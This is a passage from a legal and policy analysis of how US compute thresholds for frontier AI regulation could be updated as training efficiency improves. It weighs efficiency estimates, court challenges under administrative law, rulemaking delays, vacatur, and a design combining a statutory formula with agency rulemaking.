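Most of the missing gain appeared only in large models. Around 2017, researchers began replacing an older language model design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all leading models now use. The transformer saves a much larger share of the computation in large training runs than in small ones. Including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain. They concluded that small models had improved far more slowly than people had assumed, and that any measure of efficiency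 depends heavily on the size of the models compared.

Spread evenly over 11 years, a 6,930-fold gain corresponds to a halving time of about 10 months, and a hundredfold gain to about 20 months. These averages are rough, but they show how much model size can matter.

More recent estimates of efficiency gains still vary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined many tests into a single scale to keep measuring progress after models had mastered the older tests. Its estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

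The table shows where each estimate would put a threshold of 10^26 operations after two years, without a safety margin.

| Estimate | Halving time | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Sixtyfold a year | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval | 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Threefold a year | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
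| Gundlach and colleagues, including the effect of scale | about 10 months | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of the interval | 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small-model limit | at least 20 months | at least 4.4 × 10^25 |

The two ends of the 2024 interval differ by a factor of more than eight after two years and about 25 after three. The central estimate is more likely to be right than either end, but a developer whose model falls between the two ends has a good reason to sue.

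The agency could still use the index as evidence if the interval were wide, because *State Farm* and *Baltimore Gas* both allow agencies to act under uncertainty. Using an estimate for the wrong models or years would be a bigger problem. NIST should therefore measure recent models trained with roughly the amount of computation at issue, test the capability in the statute as directly as it safely can, and publish a range as well as a central estimate.

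The switch to transformers makes recent data especially important. Developers can't gain that advantage a second time, so a long-run average that includes it might overstate current progress. But newer inventions might be at least as valuable, and only new measurements could show whether they are.

### A challenge by a newly covered developer

Suppose a developer is about to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations. The old threshold of 10^26 would not have covered the model, but the Secretary's new threshold of 10^25 does. If the true halving time were more than 12 months, the threshold would be above 2 × 10^25 even with the 20 percent margin. During the comment period, the developer submitted its own records, which show a halving time of 13 months.

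The developer could first argue that the index tracks general performance, while Congress told the Secretary to cover models with a specific dangerous capability. That is partly a legal argument, so the judge would owe the Secretary less deference. The Secretary's best answer would be test results showing that models usually acquire the dangerous capability at about the same level of general performance. Without such results, this could be the developer's strongest argument, and recalculating the halving time would not fix the problem.

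The developer would next cite Gundlach and colleagues to argue that, if NIST had measured efficiency mainly in training runs of 10^26 operations or more, its halving time might be too short for a model one-fifth that size. The agency could reply that it had also tested models between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations and found similar gains. Judges would probably accept that reply even if other experts disagreed, because deciding how far test results apply is the kind of judgment *State Farm* leaves to agencies.

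The developer would have a much better chance if the agency had ignored its data. A sentence in the final rule saying that the Secretary "considered all comments" would not be enough after *Ohio*. The agency should explain, for example, that the developer's records covered only two training runs, or that it had switched to more expensive training data between them. Government lawyers could not supply that explanation later, because courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when issuing it.

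The safety margin could also be challenged. If NIST had already adjusted its estimate for secret training methods, subtracting another 20 percent would count the same uncertainty twice. The agency would need to explain what the margin covers and why it chose 20 percent instead of 5 or 50. It would not have to prove that 20 percent was the only correct figure, but a court could easily strike down a margin that the agency had not explained.

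The developer might argue that the Secretary should have exempted models that pass a safety test. *State Farm* does not require agencies to consider every alternative. The agency in that case had to consider the airbag option because it was already part of the rule the agency was repealing. The Secretary would therefore have to respond to an exemption that already existed, or one that many commenters had proposed in detail, but not to one that the developer first raised in court.

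The agency would probably win if it had published its data, tested models of the relevant size and answered the significant comments. It would probably lose if it had simply multiplied 10^26 by a figure from a 2024 paper and ignored evidence that the figure did not apply.

The developer could ask the court to suspend the threshold while the case was pending. In *Ohio*, the Supreme Court found serious harms on both sides and decided mainly on which side was likely to win. The developer would cite compliance costs it could never recover from the government, and the agency would cite the danger of leaving a capable model unregulated.

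If the developer won, the judge would not choose a new threshold. If the judge ruled that the Secretary had no power to issue the number, the judge would normally vacate it, and the previous threshold would usually apply again. If the only problem was a missing explanation, the judge would send the rule back to the agency and might leave it in force in the meantime, which lower courts call remand without vacatur. When deciding whether to vacate a rule, these courts generally consider how serious the mistake was and how much disruption vacatur would cause.

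The Supreme Court has never squarely approved remand without vacatur, in which a court returns a rule to the agency but leaves it in force. But it wrote in *Seven County* that a flawed environmental study does not always require a court to cancel the project, and Marotta's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* suggests that this could be an implicit endorsement. A judge reviewing a threshold would have to weigh the developer's compliance costs if it stays in force against the risk that vacating it would release other companies from their duties. Vacatur seems more likely if the agency ignored the main objection than if it left out a minor calculation. Whether the court vacates or only remands, the agency could later adopt the same number with better reasons, unless the court had held that the statute forbids it.

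### Why export-control thresholds rarely face this review

Export controls also use technical thresholds, and the Commerce Department has changed them many times. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of certain closed AI models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

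Courts have decided little about how the department chooses such numbers, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the department's work from the APA. The exemption covers the APA's rules on notice and comment and on judicial review, although companies still get a hearing before the department can fine them. An exporter normally could not sue the department for ignoring its comments or using a poor estimate.

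An exporter could still argue that a rule violated the Constitution or that the department had plainly exceeded its powers, but the second claim rarely succeeds. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw at the end of a football game.

The long history of changing export thresholds shows that an agency can administer such numbers and that Congress can exempt them from ordinary review, but not that courts have found the department's methods reasonable. The department could not use the exemption to impose general safety duties on American developers, because the 2018 Act authorizes controls on exports and certain related activities, not on training a model for domestic use.

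Congress could write a similar exemption into a domestic compute statute, but that would remove one of the main protections against a careless or politically motivated threshold and could make the statute harder to defend against a nondelegation challenge. In *Touby*, the case on temporary drug bans, the Supreme Court noted that defendants could still challenge a ban when the government prosecuted them. A compute statute that barred early lawsuits would be easier to defend if it let developers contest the threshold when the agency tried to fine them.

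## How quickly each route works and how long its results last

How long it takes to change a compute threshold depends on whether the change is made by Congress, a formula, an agency or an independent board, and some of these changes would be much easier to undo than others. An agency can usually act without a vote in Congress, but a later administration can reverse its decision. An act of Congress is hard to undo but may come years late.

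### What delay costs

While officials work on a new number, the computation needed for the capability keeps falling. If a threshold rests on data that are L months old and the halving time is h months, the threshold is too high by a factor of

2^(L/h)

Suppose an agency reviews its threshold every 24 months, takes 12 months over each rulemaking, and must then wait 180 days before the new number applies. The FRONTIER Act has the same review period and wait, but it would not let the official lower the threshold. Each new number is based on data about 18 months old when it takes effect. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the number is already 4.8 times too high. After another 24 months in force, the data are 42 months old and the number is 2^(42/8), or about 38, times too high. If the agency had set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a developer could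 by then reach the same capability with 2.6 × 10^24.

The result depends heavily on the halving time. At 42 months, the factor is about 8 if the halving time is 14 months and about 340 if it is five months. Both halving times are within the range of a well-known estimate.

Scheduling several years of forecast reductions in one rule would help. If the agency assumed a halving time of eight months and the true figure were 14, the threshold at 42 months would be 4.8 times too low, compared with 8 times too high if it had never been reduced. If the true figure were five months, the threshold would be about 9 times too high instead of 340. The forecast reduces the error in both cases, but a threshold that is too low covers harmless models, and their developers would have good reason to sue.

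### How long rulemaking takes

Twelve months is close to the shortest published average for completing a rule. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* examined 361 economically significant rules that agencies issued between 2005 and 2014. The median time from a rule's first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda to final publication was 401 days, or about 13 months. Nearly half of the rules took less than a year.

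Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* used more than 20 years of data from the same agenda and found that such rules took 2.4 years on average, rising to 3.4 years for those finished in 2015. An older GAO study of 16 rules found an average of about four years, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

Part of the gap between these figures is statistical, because a few very slow rules raise an average much more than a median. Cato's median also includes 22 rules that agencies issued without first proposing them, and it rises to 440 days when those are left out. The two groups' numbers are compatible, even though Cato thinks agencies regulate too easily and Public Citizen thinks they regulate too slowly. A routine update might take about a year, while a contested one could easily take three. An advance notice, which is a request for views before the agency drafts a proposal,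 also suggests that a rule will be slow. Economically significant rules that began with one took more than four years on average, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016).

The formal steps account for only part of the time a rulemaking takes. Comment periods usually last 30 to 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). White House review typically takes about two and a half months (Competitive Enterprise Institute, *A note on rule reviews at OMB*) and may happen twice, before the proposal and before the final rule. A threshold update could need this review even if it cost companies less than $100 million, because the review also covers rules that raise "novel legal or policy issues". The agency spends most of the remaining time on its own analysis and on answering comments. An official index would shorten that work, since the agency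 would not have to measure efficiency from scratch for each rule.

Political priority also affects how quickly agencies finish rules. Cato counted 61 major rules that agencies finished by the end of 2012 under the 2010 financial reform and health care laws. Congress can create some urgency by setting deadlines. The House text of the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to write the rules on safety frameworks and on licensing outside verifiers, which are much bigger jobs than changing one number. It sets no deadline for finishing a threshold rule.

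GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies skipped the proposal stage for 128 of 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, including 55 that responded to the COVID-19 pandemic. Twelve of the 128 were direct final rules, which take effect on a set date unless somebody files an adverse comment. A developer could stop a lower threshold issued this way by filing one such comment, so the procedure would be useful for little more than correcting an arithmetic error.

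### Comparing the delays

Under the draft formula discussed earlier, the Secretary uses the efficiency index as it stands on April 1, and the new threshold applies for a year from July 1. The index value is therefore three months old when the threshold takes effect and 15 months old when the next threshold replaces it.

The timing of approval by Congress is harder to predict. S. 2938 requires both a rulemaking and a joint resolution. If the rulemaking takes 12 months and Congress takes 15 weeks to vote, as it did on the Boundary Waters mining ban, the data would be about 15.5 months old when the new threshold takes effect. They would be newer than under ordinary rulemaking on the FRONTIER Act's timetable, but only because S. 2938 has no 180-day wait.

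The table assumes a halving time of eight months. For rulemaking and congressional approval, it also assumes that the agency starts a new update every two years, even if it has not finished the last one.

| Route | Age of the data, first to last day | Too high on the first day | Too high on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual formula | 3 to 15 months | 1.3 times | 3.7 times |
| Congress, with a prompt vote each time | 15.5 to 39.5 months | 3.8 times | 31 times |
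| Rulemaking, assumed 12 months | 18 to 42 months | 4.8 times | 38 times |
| Rulemaking, Cato's median | 19 to 43 months | 5.3 times | 42 times |
| Rulemaking, Public Citizen's average | 35 to 59 months | 20 times | 160 times |
| Rulemaking, GAO's average | 54 to 78 months | 110 times | 860 times |

If Congress skipped one of its votes, which are due every two years, the threshold would be about 245 times too high just before the next approval. The formula's advantage also grows when progress is faster. With a halving time of five months, the formula's threshold would be 8 times too high on the last day, compared with 340 times under a 12-month rulemaking.

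These figures depend on training compute remaining a good measure of capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that even regular updates by experts would not keep a compute threshold useful if capability came increasingly from other sources. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but did better than many larger models at mathematics and coding. They would instead regulate companies according to their annual spending on AI research or computing.

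### Stays and vacatur

A court can pause even a prompt update during a lawsuit (a stay) or cancel it (vacatur). With a halving time of eight months, a two-year stay that left the old threshold in force would widen the gap by another factor of eight, even if the agency eventually won.

Under the traditional view, vacatur cancels a rule for everyone, so one developer's victory would restore the old threshold for the whole industry. The government argues instead that the APA's instruction to "set aside" an unlawful rule lets courts disregard it only for the parties who sued. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) recounts that at a 2022 argument, Chief Justice Roberts said judges on his former court vacated rules "five times before breakfast" and called the government's position "fairly radical".

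The dispute became more important in June 2025, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* limited nationwide injunctions, which bar officials from enforcing a policy against anyone. The Court did not rule on vacatur under the APA. Sohoni's *In CASA You Missed It* (2026) stresses that the decision left this and several other forms of broad relief intact. Lower courts have mostly continued as before. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) reports that several refused to extend the decision to universal stays or vacatur under the APA.

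The Supreme Court may soon decide whether the APA allows universal vacatur at all. The government asked it to do so on October 14, 2026, and a statistical model on the case's page at Supreme Court Report, *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026), estimates a 76 percent chance that the Court will take the case. The Court has already agreed to hear a narrower question in an immigration case and plans to hear argument in December (Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). It could decide that case based on the wording of an immigration statute, without affecting other agencies' rules.

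If the government won, a developer who defeated a threshold of 1.25 × 10^25 would go back to the old number while its competitors stayed under the new one until they sued too. The agency would keep most of its update, but two companies training identical models could have different duties. But exempting a safety group that challenged a threshold as too high would achieve nothing, because the agency doesn't regulate the group. Justice Kavanaugh has given this as a reason to keep full vacatur, because people who benefit from regulation would otherwise have no remedy.

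### Late challenges by new companies

A threshold that survives its first lawsuits may face new ones years later. The Supreme Court's *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) concerned a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018. In 2021 it joined a lawsuit over a 2011 Federal Reserve rule that capped the fees merchants pay on debit card transactions. Plaintiffs generally must sue the federal government within six years after a claim "first accrues". Lower courts had counted from the rule's publication, so the period would have ended in 2017, before the truck stop opened.

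The Court ruled six to three for the truck stop. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that a claim accrues when the plaintiff can sue, which under the APA is only after the agency's action injures them. Each new company therefore gets its own six years to sue. The Federal Reserve objected that agencies and established businesses need rules to become final at some point. Barrett answered that Congress could have written a different deadline.

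An AI developer founded in 2033 could use this ruling to challenge a threshold rule from 2028. It would rarely bother to challenge a threshold that later updates had replaced. The rule that sets how NIST measures efficiency is a better target, because it might stay in force for a decade and every later threshold would depend on it.

Congress can mostly prevent this by requiring lawsuits to be filed within, say, 60 days of a rule's publication. As the Court noted, many statutes already start the filing period when an agency acts. If the agency later tried to penalize a developer, the developer could still argue that the rule exceeded the agency's authority, unless Congress validly restricted that defense too. A drawback of a short deadline is that companies founded after it passes cannot meet it.

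### Reversal by a later administration

Executive Order 14110 shows how quickly a threshold can disappear when no statute requires it. The order set interim reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations and, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes, 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Setting them required no public comment or vote, and neither did revoking the order, which President Trump did about 15 months later.

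If the Commerce Department had issued the threshold by regulation under an express delegation, removing it would have taken another rulemaking. The Supreme Court also requires a more detailed explanation than usual when an agency contradicts its earlier factual findings or upsets plans people made in reliance on the old rule. Slow rulemaking is useful here because it gives developers some confidence that a threshold will last through a training run.

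The available data suggest that outright reversals are rare. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) examined 96 decisions between 2004 and 2024 in which the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Agencies later reversed only three of the rules. But the study counts a reversal only when an agency adopts a wholly inconsistent reading of the statute. An agency that raised a threshold from 10^25 to 10^27 operations might release most developers from the law without changing its reading. The study therefore offers some reassurance that an agency's claim to have the power to set a threshold will last, but much less that the number itself will.

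Winning in court doesn't always protect a rule from a new administration either. In June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out an appeals court decision that had upheld Biden-era efficiency standards for furnaces and water heaters. It told the lower court to reconsider because the Trump administration intended to revise the standards (Law360, *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules*). The order didn't cancel the standards themselves, but it reopened a case the government had already won.

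Congress can also cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act, though it mostly does so after a change of administration. Repealing a number or formula in a statute requires an ordinary law, which a minority in the Senate can usually block.

### The four routes side by side

The delays in this table assume the 12-month rulemaking and the timetables described above. An independent board would normally have to follow the same notice-and-comment procedure as any other agency.

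| | Approval by Congress | Statutory formula | Agency rulemaking | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A joint resolution for each number | One statute containing the formula | Express delegation | Express delegation, plus protection from removal |
| Age of the data in force | 15.5 to 39.5 months, or more if Congress skips a vote | 3 to 15 months | 18 to 42 months | 18 to 42 months |
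| Main legal risk | Very little, if Congress enacts the number itself | Errors, a missing index, or too much discretion in making the index | Poor reasoning, or a number beyond the agency's authority | Loss of removal protection, plus the same risks as agency rulemaking |
| Who can reverse it | Congress, by a new law | Congress, by a new law | A later administration by rule, Congress, or a court | The board by rule, Congress, or a court |
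| If it fails | The old number stays | A fallback clause applies, if Congress wrote one | The previous threshold usually returns | The President controls the board, which usually keeps its powers |

The formula has the shortest delay and is hard to repeal. But a bad index would also be hard to repeal, and it would lower the threshold every year until Congress acted. Agency rulemaking can correct that mistake, which is a good reason to combine the two.

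### Combining the routes

A combined statute would use the formula for ordinary annual updates, within numerical limits. This removes most of the delay and leaves officials little opportunity to favor particular companies. It also creates a new risk that the threshold will follow the index even when the index is wrong. Limits on each year's change reduce that risk but slow the response to a real breakthrough.

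NIST would use rulemaking to change how it measures efficiency. Congress can't settle in advance every technical question that will arise, and a formula without a way to answer new ones would soon become obsolete. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether developers should count the computation they spend generating artificial training data, or count computation twice when they restart a failed run. The old method would stay in use during the rulemaking, so a three-year dispute would make the index less accurate but would not freeze the threshold. The old method would also remain in use if a court stayed the new one.

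An administration could change the method to get the number it wants. Publishing the index under both methods for a year, as the draft formula provides, would help if the new method affected the threshold only after that year. *Corner Post* shows why Congress should also set a short deadline for lawsuits over the method.

Any threshold outside the numerical limits would need a vote of Congress. This protects small developers from a huge expansion of the law that no elected official supported, and it makes a challenge under the major questions doctrine much less likely, but it also brings back the risk that Congress does nothing. A threshold that started at 10^26 operations would fall to a lower limit of 10^24 after about four and a half years if it halved every eight months, or nearly eight years if it halved every 14 months. Congress could schedule a protected vote for the fourth year, so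 that it had to consider the limit before the threshold reached it.

Congress could also let the Secretary set a threshold beyond the limits for 12 months, after which it would lapse unless Congress approved it. This should satisfy *Chadha*, because the threshold would expire under the original statute rather than by a one-chamber vote. The government could then respond to a sudden gain in efficiency, but developers might have to prepare for duties that disappeared a year later. The power would also need its own criteria, or it would invite a nondelegation challenge.

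The last part is a fallback threshold for when a court vacates an update. Without one, the threshold would usually return to its previous level, and a developer with a weak case might sue just to keep the old threshold for a few years. The fallback should be independent of the index, because the court may have found the index unlawful. Congress could write a simple schedule into the statute that halves the threshold every 12 months. Starting from 10^26, the schedule would give 2.5 × 10^25 after two years. If the true halving time were eight months, that would be twice the correct figure, while a return to 10^26 would be eight times the correct figure.

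A fixed schedule would become less accurate every year and would keep lowering the threshold even if progress stopped. An agency that preferred the fallback threshold might also be slow to fix its own rule. Congress could limit both problems by ending the schedule after three years and requiring the agency to issue a replacement before then.
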